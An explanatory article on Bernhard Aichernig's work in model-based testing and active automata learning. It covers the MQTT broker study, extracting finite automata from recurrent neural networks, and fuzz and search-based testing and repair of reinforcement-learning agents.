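# Bernhard Aichernig's work on model-based testing and model learning for AI systems

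## Testing from models and learning models from tests

Bernhard K. Aichernig is an Austrian computer scientist who works on formal methods, which use mathematical models to specify, test and verify software. He spent more than 27 years at Graz University of Technology, with a break at the United Nations University in Macau from 2002 to 2006, and has headed the Institute of Formal Models and Verification at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) since April 2025. He is also a key researcher in BilAI, an Austrian Science Fund cluster. According to JKU's *AI Made in Austria*, BilAI aims to combine symbolic AI, which uses defined rules of logic, with sub-symbolic AI, which is based on machine learning.

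Much of Aichernig's research generates tests from formal models of programs and builds such models from tests. He described the second activity as "we learn formal models" in *Two Open PhD Positions as Graduate Teaching Assistant* (2025), an advertisement for posts in his Linz group. He and his coauthors first applied both methods to ordinary software such as network protocols, and later to neural networks, agents that learn by trial and error, and code generated by language models.

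### Model-based testing

Testers have traditionally written test cases by hand, from the requirements and their knowledge of the program. In model-based testing, a tool generates the test cases from a formal model of how the system should behave. Aichernig, Mostowski and colleagues (2018), in *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing*, describe the usual process, in which an algorithm derives abstract test cases from the model, an adapter translates them into concrete inputs, and the tool compares the system's outputs with those the model prescribes. The tool does not need access to the system's code.

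To determine what passing a test suite shows about a system, testing theorists assume that the system can be described by an unknown model of the same mathematical kind as the specification. Conformance is then a relation between this model and the specification. A test method is sound if it never rejects a conforming system, and exhaustive if it can reject every non-conforming one; a method with both properties is complete. Soundness is easier to achieve, because it is enough to fail a system only for outputs that the specification rules out. Exhaustiveness requires either infinitely many tests or a limit on the size of the unknown model.

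The model in most of this work is a Mealy machine, a tuple ⟨Q, q₀, I, O, δ, λ⟩. Q is a finite set of states with initial state q₀, and I and O are finite sets of inputs and outputs. The function δ gives the next state for each state and input, and λ gives the output. Two machines are equivalent if λ₁(q₀₁, s) = λ₂(q₀₂, s) for every finite input sequence s. A sequence for which the outputs differ is a counterexample.

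All this assumes that somebody has written the model. Aichernig and his coauthors call that a "highly non-trivial assumption", because in practice models are often missing or incomplete. They address this by learning models from tests.

### Angluin's learning loop

Active automata learning builds a model of a system by experimenting on it. Most algorithms in use are based on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, and rely on two kinds of query. An output query is a single test in which the algorithm resets the system, feeds in a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. An equivalence query checks whether the hypothesis, the model that the algorithm currently proposes, matches the system. It returns either yes or a counterexample.

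L* keeps its observations in a table. Each row stands for an input sequence already applied, each column for a sequence to try next, and each cell holds the resulting output. For now, L* treats rows with identical entries as the same state. *A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for machines that only accept or reject. For Mealy machines, it works as follows.

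1. Fill the table with output queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that one further input never leads to a row unlike all those already standing for states. If it does, add that row.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that two rows that look alike still look alike after the same further input. If they do not, add a column that tells them apart.
4. Once both checks succeed, read off a hypothesis with one state per distinct row.
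5. Put the equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, add it and all its prefixes as rows and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

A toy message broker, which passes messages between clients, accepts two inputs, "connect" (c) and "publish" (p). When it is off, c gives "ack" and turns it on, while p gives "none". When it is on, p gives "ack", but another c breaks the protocol, so the broker replies "closed" and turns off. After the second "closed", it locks permanently, and c gives "refused" while p gives "none".

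The table begins with the columns c and p and one row, for the empty sequence, with the entries (ack, none). After one c the entries are (closed, ack), which match no existing row, so the algorithm adds a row for c. The sequences p, cc and cp each have the same entries as one of these two rows. The table is now closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis has two states, off and on, and c switches between them.

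The hypothesis is sensible but wrong. For the input ccccc, it predicts ack, closed, ack, closed, ack, but the broker returns refused instead of the final ack.

The algorithm now adds the prefixes of ccccc as rows. The rows for c and ccc look alike, yet one more c takes the first to (ack, none) and the second to (refused, none). A new column, cc, separates them. That in turn reveals a difference between the empty sequence and cc, which had also looked alike, and a column for ccc settles it. With only the last output of each sequence in the cells, the table reads:

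| Inputs so far | c | p | cc | ccc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | ack | none | closed | ack |
| c | closed | ack | ack | closed |
| cc | ack | none | closed | refused |
| ccc | closed | ack | refused | refused |
| cccc | refused | none | refused | refused |

The row for ccccc repeats the last one. The five distinct rows give five states: off, on, off after one closure, on after one closure, and locked. The second hypothesis is correct.

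Learning the correct model in the toy case depended on finding the sequence ccccc. No one can directly check whether a hypothesis is equivalent to a black box, so in practice the learning tool runs a batch of tests and accepts the hypothesis if they all pass. The two-state hypothesis agrees with the broker on all 30 sequences of one to four inputs, and on 31 of the 32 sequences of five. A random five-step test therefore exposes the error with probability 1/32, and 95 such tests bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. If the broker locked after the tenth "closed" instead of the second, the shortest counterexample would be 21 connects in a row, and a random test of that length would hit it about once in two million tries.

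One systematic alternative, the W-method from the 1970s, always finds a counterexample if one exists, provided the system has no more states than a bound the tester sets in advance. The number of tests it needs grows exponentially with the difference in size between the hypothesis and the system, so Aichernig and colleagues consider it impractical for industrial use. Aichernig and Tappler have used another alternative, mutation, in which they plant small faults in the hypothesis and keep the tests that reveal them.

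### The 2018 survey and the MQTT brokers

Aichernig wrote the 2018 survey chapter with Wojciech Mostowski, Mohammad Reza Mousavi, Martin Tappler and Masoumeh Taromirad. They divide the research into two strands. In test-based learning, tests check and correct a hypothesis, as in step 5 above. In learning-based testing, a learned model replaces the specification that model-based testing needs but seldom has. They classify the work by type of model (functions and logical structures, finite state machines, labelled transition systems), purpose of testing (conformance, stated requirements, security, integration, regression and a few more) and domain (embedded systems, network and security protocols, web services, models of biological systems). The survey covers ordinary software and has no AI systems among its cases.

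Berg and colleagues showed theoretically in 2005 that a conformance test suite for a model contains enough information to learn that model, and that the observations made in learning a model form a conformance test suite for it. But if a tester learns a model from a faulty program and then tests the same program against it, the program passes despite the fault. The survey endorses a warning from the computer scientist Jan Tretmans about this circularity.

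One of the survey's cases avoids the problem by comparing programs with each other. Tappler, Aichernig and Bloem (2017), in *Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning*, studied five brokers for MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol for small networked devices. They learned a Mealy machine of each broker and compared the machines in pairs. When two machines differed, they replayed the input sequence on both brokers to rule out a learning error, then read the MQTT standard to see which broker, if either, was at fault.

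They found 18 bugs across four of the five brokers and none in the fifth, Mosquitto. Users had already reported four of the bugs. The simplest bug resembles the toy example. The standard requires a broker to disconnect a client that sends a second connect request, but the HBMQTT broker ignored the request and stayed connected. A subtler bug takes five steps to reach. One client leaves a message for the broker to publish and keep if the connection drops, the connection drops, and another client then subscribes to the topic twice. The broker must send the stored message both times, but ActiveMQ and emqttd sent it only once. Few testers would think to subscribe twice, but the learning covers such unusual behaviour because a Mealy machine defines an output for every input in every state.

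Learning the models required a good deal of simplification. A real broker accepts an enormous range of packets, so the researchers wrote seven "mappers", each translating a handful of abstract inputs into packets and the replies back into symbols. If no reply came within a set time (25 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the broker), the mapper recorded silence. When one client received several messages at once, the mapper sorted them alphabetically, because chance differences in arrival order would otherwise have looked like contradictions. Sorting discards information, since the standard constrains the order of some messages. The researchers also left out the protocol's ping function, which depends on time.

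The runs were still slow. With a mapper for two clients and nine inputs, learning an 18-state model of ActiveMQ took more than 110 minutes, most of it spent on equivalence queries. People also had to sort through the differences between models. One pair gave seven counterexamples under the basic comparison and 24 under a more thorough one, all caused by the same two bugs. The method also cannot detect a fault that all five brokers share. The study is strong evidence that learning finds real bugs in independently written programs, but it does not estimate how many bugs the method missed.

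### Open problems and later work

The survey ends with three problems that also arose in the MQTT study. People still had to design most abstractions by hand. Systems that involve time or chance need richer models than a Mealy machine. Research on learned models rarely included any measure of confidence, although Angluin had discussed a probabilistic version of her method in 1987.

Abstraction has become less manual, at least where source code is available. *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata for Reactive Programs* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the mapper during learning, and reports that on 120 benchmarks the method learned 32 more models than the previous best and cut average learning time by 55.6 per cent. *Formal Methods Meet AI Guidance for Correct Software Development* (2026) uses AI to propose the input symbols and write the code behind them, and demonstrates this on a real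 web application. Neither approach removes the work of connecting a learning tool to a live system. Aichernig, Muškardin and Pferscher (2022) name this work as a practical obstacle in *Active vs. Passive*, which compares active learning with passive learning from existing logs.

The Graz group did much of the work on richer models itself. TU Graz's publication list includes methods for timed automata (2022) and Markov decision processes (2021), in which an action leads to its next states with given probabilities. AALpy, the group's open-source Python library, supports Markov decision processes as well as the deterministic machines.

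AALpy also supports "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which partly addresses how confident one can be in a learned model. It replaces the equivalence query with a random sample of tests, large enough that a hypothesis that passes them all is, with high probability, wrong on only a small fraction of inputs drawn the same way. For the broker that locks after ten closures, the two-state hypothesis is wrong on one random 21-step test in two million, so it is an excellent model by this measure but a poor one for finding out whether the broker can lock.

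Noise is a further difficulty, because standard learning algorithms expect the same inputs to give the same outputs every time. The software that Tappler and his coauthors used stopped at the first contradiction. Three of their 35 learning experiments failed for this reason, and they dropped some other brokers from the study. In *It's Not a Feature, It's a Bug*, Wallner, Aichernig and Burghard (2024) instead used recorded traces that may contain errors, such as lost messages. They state the search for a model as a partial Max-SAT problem, in which some logical constraints must hold and as many of the rest as possible should. The solver returns a deterministic machine that contradicts the fewest observations. Their method recovered the correct model in three industrial cases.

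Wallner, Aichernig and colleagues (2026) extended this to active learning in *Active Automata Learning from Noisy Data*, presented at the FM 2026 conference in Tokyo, with an algorithm called APMSL and a framework that turns passive learning algorithms into active ones. The approach suits deterministic systems observed through a channel that sometimes garbles the data. If a bug makes a broker refuse one valid connection in a thousand, the procedure may discard the refusals as noise and miss the bug.

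In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) review 52 papers on learning-based testing and describe the field as being in its early stages. Fortz and colleagues list 35 open challenges, including how to use model learning to obtain symbolic models of machine-learning systems.

### The argument in four premises

Aichernig takes up that challenge in his later papers. Their common idea is that, although nobody can read a learning system's workings, testers can check the system once they have learned a formal model of its behaviour. The four premises below are a reconstruction from what the methods need to work, and Aichernig has not listed them himself. The MQTT study is relevant to each.

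1. *At some level of abstraction, the system's behaviour fits a finite model.* For the brokers this held after the mappers had simplified the traffic, and not in every experiment even then.

2. *Testing can find the errors in the learned model.* Two of the MQTT models were wrong because the equivalence queries had used too few tests. The researchers noticed only when they compared those models with models of other brokers, and they then raised the number of test steps.

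3. *There is a stated property or a reference to check the model against.* MQTT has a written standard with numbered requirements, and there were four other brokers for comparison. Without the standard, a difference between two brokers would have shown only that they differ.

4. *A verdict on the model carries over to the system.* When the verdict is "faulty", this is easy to confirm, because the tester can replay the offending inputs on the real system. A verdict of "no fault found" has no such replay. It is only as good as the tests that the model passed during learning.

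The difference between the two verdicts matters most in black-box checking, which Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1999. The tester starts with a property in formal logic, for example that no connection is ever refused. The learning algorithm produces a hypothesis, and a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model, looks for a violation. If it finds one, the tester replays the violating sequence on the system. If the violation is real, the system has a bug. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample that the learning algorithm uses to improve the hypothesis. If the model checker finds no violation, conformance tests look for errors in the hypothesis, and the loop continues until the property and the tests both pass.

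Aichernig and colleagues warn that black-box checking can guarantee only that either the verified property holds or the system has more states than the tester assumed. The toy broker shows how weak this guarantee can be. Its two-state hypothesis never refuses a connection, so the model checker finds no violation. If the tester assumes at most three states, no test in the W-method suite needs more than four inputs, and the broker passes them all. Yet it refuses the client on the fifth connect. The guarantee is still correct because the broker has five states, more than the tester assumed.

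## Finite-state models of neural networks and how their errors are found

An equivalence query that misses a counterexample leaves an error in the learned model. In the broker example, the algorithm had merged two "off" states, one before any violation and one after the first, and the shortest test that could tell them apart was five connects in a row. Aichernig and Martin Tappler found a more efficient way to look for such errors in models of network protocols, using the hypothesis to choose the tests. Aichernig's group later applied the same principle to neural networks.

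### The cost of the W-method

Each test in the W-method consists of inputs that lead to a state of the hypothesis, a sequence of arbitrary inputs, and one of a few sequences whose outputs distinguish the states. If the hypothesis has n states and the tester assumes that the system has at most m, the test suite must include every middle sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs. Its size therefore grows as |I|^(m−n+1), where |I| is the number of inputs.

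The toy broker has two inputs and five real states, three more than the two-state hypothesis, so there are 2⁴ = 16 middle runs of full length for each state. With the nine inputs of the ActiveMQ experiment, the same gap gives 9⁴ = 6,561. Each further state the tester allows for multiplies this number by nine, and nobody knows the true number of states in advance.

### Splitting states on purpose

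Aichernig and Tappler published their alternative in 2017 and a larger evaluation in 2019. The method targets a mistake that learning algorithms typically make, which is to treat two sequences as leading to the same state because no test has yet distinguished them. It creates mutants of the hypothesis by splitting a state in two and giving the copy a different output at the end of a chosen suffix of k inputs. A test that exposes a mutant also checks whether the real system contains that split.

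In the broker's two-state hypothesis, the sequences p and cc both lead to "off". In one mutant, cc leads instead to a copy of "off" that differs only in the last output after a further ccc. The shortest test that exposes this mutant is ccccc, which also refutes the hypothesis when run on the real broker. The tester does not need to know in advance which suffix matters, because with k = 3 and two inputs the method creates a mutant for each of the eight possible suffixes.

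One equivalence query then runs as follows.

1. Generate a large pool of tests (50,000 to 300,000 in the experiments). Each test alternates short random walks with direct routes to randomly chosen transitions of the hypothesis.
2. Create the mutants, and draw a sample if there are too many.
3. Compute which mutants each test would expose. This step uses only the hypothesis and costs no interaction with the system.
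4. Select tests one at a time, preferring those that expose the most mutants not yet covered.
5. Run the selected tests on the system. Any output that differs from the hypothesis gives a counterexample.

If every test passes, the system contains none of the mutants that the tests covered. Longer suffixes remain a problem because there are so many of them. For the broker that locks after ten closures, the shortest suffix that separates the two "off" states is 19 connects long, and there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 suffixes of that length. In their 2019 experiments, Aichernig and Tappler used suffixes of two inputs and relied on the random parts of the tests to find differences that need longer ones.

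They evaluated the method on 16 implementations of three network protocols (TCP, MQTT and TLS), simulating each from a previously learned model. For each randomised method, they raised the number of tests until all 50 repeated runs produced the correct model. On Ubuntu's TCP server, which has 57 states, mutation needed 51.5 times fewer test steps for equivalence queries than the partial W-method, a variant of the W-method that uses fewer tests, and reduced the total learning effort by a factor of 29.5. Undirected random testing learned the correct model in only 4 of 50 runs on this server, even with a million tests. For the MQTT broker VerneMQ, where one step takes 0.6 seconds on the real system, they estimated that learning would take 3.1 hours instead of 63.9.

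Much of this gain comes from random tests that follow the hypothesis, with or without mutants. A simpler version that selects tests only to cover every transition needed 2.27 times as many steps as mutation on Ubuntu, but a third as many on the TLS server miTLS. Mutation learned all nine TLS models, while the simpler version could not reliably learn the OpenSSL models with 10,000 tests per query. Aichernig and Tappler say they probably found better settings for their own method than for its competitors, and they do not expect it to be worthwhile for systems with many more than 100 states. For larger systems, Kruger's *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) combines several test suites and shifts effort towards the ones that work best. This brought little improvement on small and medium-sized models but made it possible to learn large industrial ones that could not be learned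 before.

### AALpy and recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates its hidden state, a vector of numbers that carries information forward, and computes an output. A Mealy machine works in much the same way but has a small, fixed set of states.

To treat such a network as a black box, a learning tool needs two operations, one that resets the hidden state and one that feeds in the next symbol and returns the output. AALpy, the Graz group's Python library, requires the same two operations for any system under test. Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), which Aichernig supervised, describes the library and its use on neural networks. AALpy's models can be deterministic, nondeterministic or probabilistic, and their outputs can depend on the state alone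 or on the state and the input.

AALpy began with active learning. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) added a general framework for learning from existing logs. The framework arranges the recorded sequences in a tree with one state for every prefix, then merges pairs of states until no compatible pair remains. Merging two states can force their successors to merge, and a contradiction among the successors rules out the whole merge. The framework can make the same error as active learning. Given broker logs in which no client connects five times in a row, it would merge the two "off" states, with no further tests to correct it.

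### A correct automaton and a wrong model

Muškardin, Aichernig, Ingo Pill and Tappler first published their experiments on recurrent networks in 2022, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained networks on the Tomita grammars, seven standard benchmark languages over the symbols 0 and 1. Each language is a set of strings, and the networks had to classify strings as belonging to it or not. A small finite automaton defines each language, so the right answer is always known. Every network had two layers of 50 nodes and reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and validation data.

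The experiments used L* throughout and varied only the equivalence query:

- *Reading the hidden states.* Weiss and colleagues divide the network's hidden-state space into regions and build a second finite model from them. Where the two models disagree about a string, they run the string through the network. The result is either a counterexample or evidence that the regions are too coarse.
- *Random sampling.* Mayr and Yovine test random strings, in sufficient number for a "probably approximately correct" guarantee.
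- *Guided testing.* The Graz group uses a randomised W-method, which returns to known states of the hypothesis and explores new paths from there.

The table gives the number of states in the model each method had learned when it stopped or reached a 500-second limit.

| Language | Reading hidden states | Random sampling | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
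| Tomita 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Tomita 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Tomita 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

The five-state automaton for Tomita 3 is the one that defines the language, but it does not model the network accurately. Although the network had a perfect validation score, guided testing found strings that it misclassifies, and the hypothesis grew to thousands of states to account for them. An engineer who stopped at five states would have described the language the network was supposed to learn, but missed the network's errors.

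These errors are rare enough that casual testing can miss them. In a further comparison on Tomita 3, random sampling needed 33,929 tests to refute the five-state automaton, while guided testing needed 1,428. In the later rounds that Muškardin lists, guided testing found each counterexample within 124 tests, because each enlarged hypothesis added new states to start from.

Model size is an indirect measure of accuracy. L* adds a state only when the outputs distinguish it from the existing states, so the larger models captured more of the networks' behaviour. But size does not measure how often a model predicts the network correctly, and because of the time limit, it is unknown how much further the larger models would have grown. The results still strongly support the argument's second premise, that testing can find the errors in a learned model, with the qualification that two published methods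 stopped too early on networks this small.

### Languages that no finite automaton captures

The first premise, that some finite model fits the system's behaviour, is harder to satisfy. A finite automaton cannot recognise balanced parentheses at every nesting depth, because it would have to count without limit. The Graz group therefore trained networks on strings from automata that limit nesting to a fixed depth, such as five, and allow ordinary letters between the parentheses.

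For random sampling, they set the number of tests in the t-th equivalence query to (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + t ln 2), where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first query takes about 5,300 tests, and each later query takes about 690 more than the one before. Random sampling found two counterexamples and then no more, so its model was accepted. Guided testing refuted that model after about 166 tests on average. A version that favours inputs that change the hypothesis's state, in this case parentheses rather than letters, never needed more than 14 tests.

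The guarantee was still valid, but it covers only random strings of 4 to 20 symbols. Such strings seldom contain deep nesting because only two of the 28 symbols are parentheses. The guarantee offers little protection if users or attackers send other kinds of strings.

When no finite automaton matches a network's behaviour, equivalence queries can keep producing counterexamples forever. The tester must then limit the number of rounds or states, or test only part of the input space, such as inputs up to a maximum nesting depth. The resulting automaton is an approximation, and a property that holds for it may fail for the network outside those limits.

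The 2023 TAYSIR competition showed more clearly how good such approximations can be. Entrants had to extract simple models from pre-trained recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. Seven teams submitted solutions, and the Graz group won. Its method uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it needed no change for transformers, although Muškardin reports the results by dataset and not by architecture. In the track with yes-or-no outputs, five of the eleven networks behaved like automata with two to nine states. An eight-state model matched one of these five perfectly on the competition's test data, but stronger testing showed that ten states were needed.

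Other networks were harder to model. For one that seemed to have learned a language beyond finite automata, a model with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12 per cent, and enlarging it to 7,708 states only reduced this to 0.075 per cent. For another, the group found no meaningful structure, and stopping the learning at different points made no difference to accuracy. The 200-state model may serve well as a substitute that needs less computation than the network, but the remaining 0.12 per cent is what matters to someone looking for rare failures.

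The networks in the second track returned probabilities, so the group also had to abstract their outputs. It sorted the observed values, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals with equal numbers of values, and treated each interval as one output symbol. The models had 55 to 1,412 states and mean squared errors below one in a million, though squared errors also look small when the probabilities are small. Large input alphabets cause similar difficulties. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses them by combining passive learning with abstract interpretation, a technique that reasons about whole sets of values at once. The method extracts automata from networks with very large or even infinite alphabets.

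### Automaton states inside the network

Several methods for extracting an automaton from a network's hidden states depend on some form of the "clustering hypothesis", which holds that hidden-state vectors form groups that correspond to the automaton's states. The evidence for this hypothesis was mixed. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), an early version of the Graz group's study of the question, cites Zeng and Smyth's observation that the clusters become unstable on longer sequences.

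The study, which the group presented at the ACL conference in 2024, covered 59 languages that finite automata can define and 15 context-free languages, which also require a stack, a memory of unlimited depth. The researchers ran each validation string through the network and the true automaton in parallel and labelled every hidden-state vector with the automaton's current state. They then clustered the vectors without using the labels and measured how far each cluster mixed different states. The ambiguity of a cluster is

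−Σ p_q log_|Q| p_q,

where p_q is the share of its vectors that belong to state q, and |Q| is the number of automaton states. A cluster that contains only one state scores 0, and an even mixture of all states scores 1. If a cluster mixed equal numbers of vectors from the broker's two "off" states, it would score log₅ 2, or about 0.43.

The table shows how many of the networks with at least 80 per cent accuracy had no ambiguity. The figures for context-free languages ignore the contents of the stack. The number of states in the true automaton is n.

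| Method | Finite-automaton languages (1,350 networks) | Context-free languages (600 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on the true states | 1,235 | 43 |
| k-means with n clusters | 49 | 0 |
| k-means with 8n clusters | 783 | 10 |
| Mean shift, finest setting | 1,331 | 260 |

Networks trained on languages that a finite automaton can define usually contain the information needed to identify the automaton's states. Logistic regression, which draws flat boundaries between groups, separated the states perfectly in 91 per cent of the networks. Finding the groups without labels is harder, and k-means, a common clustering method, needed about eight clusters per state to do it reasonably well. Mean shift scored best, largely because it produced an average of 391 clusters for automata with about eight states, and many of those clusters hardly grouped anything. Choosing eight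 clusters per state also requires knowing the number of states, which a tester trying to discover the automaton does not know.

More accurate networks had cleaner clusters when a finite automaton could represent the language (a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity). This agrees with *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), which found that the automata extracted from networks for Tomita 1 to 6 tended to shrink as training continued. For context-free languages the correlation disappeared (−0.01), so even an accurate network did not necessarily have meaningful clusters. Muškardin concludes that clustering alone is not a sound basis for analysing recurrent networks and expects it to work even less well for natural language. That expectation is plausible, but the study's method cannot test it because natural language has no true automaton to compare with.

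### Networks trained to yield automata

Another approach is to constrain the training so that one can read an automaton off the finished network. Aichernig, Sandra König, Cristinel Mateis and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and applied it to subjects including Bluetooth Low Energy. They followed it with a journal version in 2024, which TU Graz lists as *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*. The network is the learning tool, and the automaton describes the system that produced the data. The method can therefore complement L* for modelling protocols, but it does not help a tester who receives a network that somebody else has already trained.

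Aichernig and colleagues had also used testing to improve a network's training data. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (2019), they used data from model-based testing to train a network to model a hybrid system, which combines digital control with continuous physical behaviour. The choice of data matters because random sequences can miss rare behaviour, just as random tests can in an equivalence query. Random sequences from the broker that locks after ten closures, for example, would give a network almost no examples of the lock taking effect.

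## Testing reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Once trained, it is harder to test than a message broker. The MQTT standard specifies the correct reply to each packet, but nobody writes down the correct move for a robot or a game character in every situation, and the reward only measures the outcome. The agent's surroundings are also partly random, so the same actions can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Serious failures may also be rare. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) chose three fairly reliable agents for a benchmark and started each from 1,000 random situations. The agents failed in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of them.

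Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, s₀, A, P, R⟩. S is the set of states, with initial state s₀, and A is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the reward for each step. A policy π: S → A is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy.

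For example, a robot on an icy ledge might have two actions, "forward" and "crawl". "Forward" moves it ahead one step with probability 0.9 and sends it over the edge with probability 0.1. When it crawls, the robot moves more slowly but never slips.

### Searching for the edge of failure

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022), which Aichernig co-wrote, presents a method that requires only that the agent stay out of unsafe states, such as losing a life in a video game, rather than a full specification. A state is bad if every policy leads from it to an unsafe state with probability 1, as when a character is already falling into a pit. A boundary state is one that isn't bad but where at least one action can lead to a bad state. The icy ledge is a boundary state because the robot can still crawl. No agent could pass a test that starts in a bad state,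 so the method looks for boundary states.

1. From the initial state, try an action and continue from the state it leads to. Repeat each action often enough to see its different outcomes.
2. On reaching an unsafe state, or a state already visited on the same path, go back and try something else.
3. Stop on reaching the goal. The successful path is the reference run.
4. Mark the states on the reference run to which the search had to return after a failed branch. These are the boundary states.

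The number of repetitions is log(1 − c)/log(1 − p), where p is the smallest probability of any outcome and c is the desired confidence of seeing it. On the ledge, it takes 22 tries to be 90 per cent confident of seeing a slip. But that confidence applies to only one outcome of one action. If a route has 20 icy spots, 22 tries at each will produce a slip at all 20 only about 13 per cent of the time.

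Each safety test replays the reference actions up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent for a set number of steps, 40 in the experiments. The test fails if the agent enters an unsafe state. In one extended suite, the agent takes over slightly before or after each boundary state. Another goes back k steps and tries every sequence of k actions before the agent takes over, which gives |A|ᵏ tests per boundary state.

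The researchers tested agents that had trained on the game Super Mario Bros. for 80,000 episodes, or attempts at the level. The agents learned through double deep Q-learning (DDQ), in which a network estimates the future reward of each action. On the simplest suite, an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10 per cent of runs, while the agent with the most available moves failed in about 38 per cent. Every agent failed on every suite, and shifting the starting points exposed some failures that the simplest suite had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

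Every test begins next to a hazard, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would die in ordinary play. They do indicate avoidable failures, since the reference run got past the same spots. The suite covers only the hazards on one route, so an agent that takes another route may meet untested ones. The method uses no learned model. The tests run in the game itself, so a failure needs no further confirmation.

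### Fuzzed runs as a yardstick

An agent can be safe and still perform badly, and for many tasks nobody knows the best possible score. The researchers therefore create a benchmark by fuzzing, or generating tests by random variation. Fuzzing tools usually draw test cases from a pool, vary them and save those that make the policy fail, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023). Tappler and colleagues look instead for varied runs that succeed. They start from the reference run and insert, delete, replace or append actions, or join the beginning of one run to the end of another. A genetic algorithm creates new runs from the best of the previous generation, favouring those that earn high rewards and reach new states. It ran for 50 generations of 50 runs each.

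A performance test replays the opening of a fuzzed run, lets the agent take over, and compares the agent's reward with the fuzzed run's. With short openings, only the well-trained agent with two moves beat the fuzzed runs. No agent trained for only 20,000 episodes came close to them. Reward alone is an unreliable guide to safety. High reward usually went with few safety failures (correlation −0.7), but among agents trained for 20,000 episodes, the safest earned the least.

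### Training and repair

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024), Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, again including Aichernig, used successful fuzzed runs as demonstrations for an agent to learn from. They first update the agent's network 200,000 times on the demonstrations, penalizing it whenever it rates another action above the demonstrated one. The agent then explores for itself, while half of each training batch still comes from the demonstrations.

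They compared this with DDQ on the first four levels of Super Mario Bros. DDQ trained for 20,000 episodes, while the new method trained for 15,000 and used another 5,000 for fuzzing. The demonstrations made little difference on levels 1 and 4, which have few obstacles. On levels 2 and 3, which need precise jumps, the new method trained successful agents and DDQ hardly progressed. One of the researchers also played and recorded 50 successful runs of each level. These human demonstrations gave slightly better results on levels 1, 2 and 4 and faster learning on level 3, but less stable training.

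A second set of experiments used gridworlds, simple mazes of squares. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box. DDQ ran for an average of 20 hours without learning the task, and the new method learned it in under two hours.

The researchers use the same demonstrations to repair the agent. They run the safety tests and collect the demonstrated actions near the states where the agent failed. They then retrain the agent on a mixture of these actions and its own runs, gradually raising the share of demonstrations from zero to half so that the policy does not change abruptly. Afterward they test again and repeat the procedure if failures remain.

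The alternative to repair, training the DDQ agent for another 15,000 episodes, did not make it safer on level 3 and could make it less safe on level 4. Repair did better, but only after two rounds. On level 3, the first round brought test failures close to zero, but the reward stayed low because the agents now failed at a point that no test covered. The researchers added demonstrations from around that point, and the second round raised the reward without bringing the test failures back. On level 4, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused others elsewhere, so overall safety fell. After the second round, one test still failed in three of the five repeated experiments.

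In a gridworld with lava, the paper's text gives a failure rate of 16 per cent of 5,000 tests before repair and 0.62 per cent after it. However, the bar chart of these results stops at 3 per cent, so the 16 may be a misprint for 1.6. If so, repair cut failures by a factor of about 2.6 rather than 26.

### Independent tests of repaired agents

These experiments evaluated each repair on the same tests that had produced the failures to be fixed, which can make the repair look better than it is. The benchmark by Kang and colleagues shows how much the choice of tests can matter. They compared five fuzzing methods and plain random testing on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), walking on two legs (BipedalWalker) and driving in a simulated city (CARLA). Each method had 12 hours per task, and they repeated every experiment five times. They counted a crash only if a second,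 more reliable agent completed the task from the same starting conditions. Like the reference run, this check was meant to rule out situations where failure was unavoidable.

MDPFuzz, a fast method that varies starting conditions, found the most crashes on every task, but random testing came second on the two simpler ones. On MountainCar, MDPFuzz found 5,861 distinct crashes and random testing found 5,731. Guiding the search helped more in the driving simulator, where MDPFuzz found 291 and random testing found 157.

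The researchers then retrained the walking agent on the crashes that each method had found. Retraining on crashes from QDFuzz, which searches for varied failures, reduced the number that QDFuzz found afterwards by 41.5 per cent. But MDPFuzz found 30.7 per cent more crashes in the same retrained agent, and the agent's failure rate from random starts rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent. Only retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short any test that resembles earlier ones, reduced the number of crashes that each of the six methods found.

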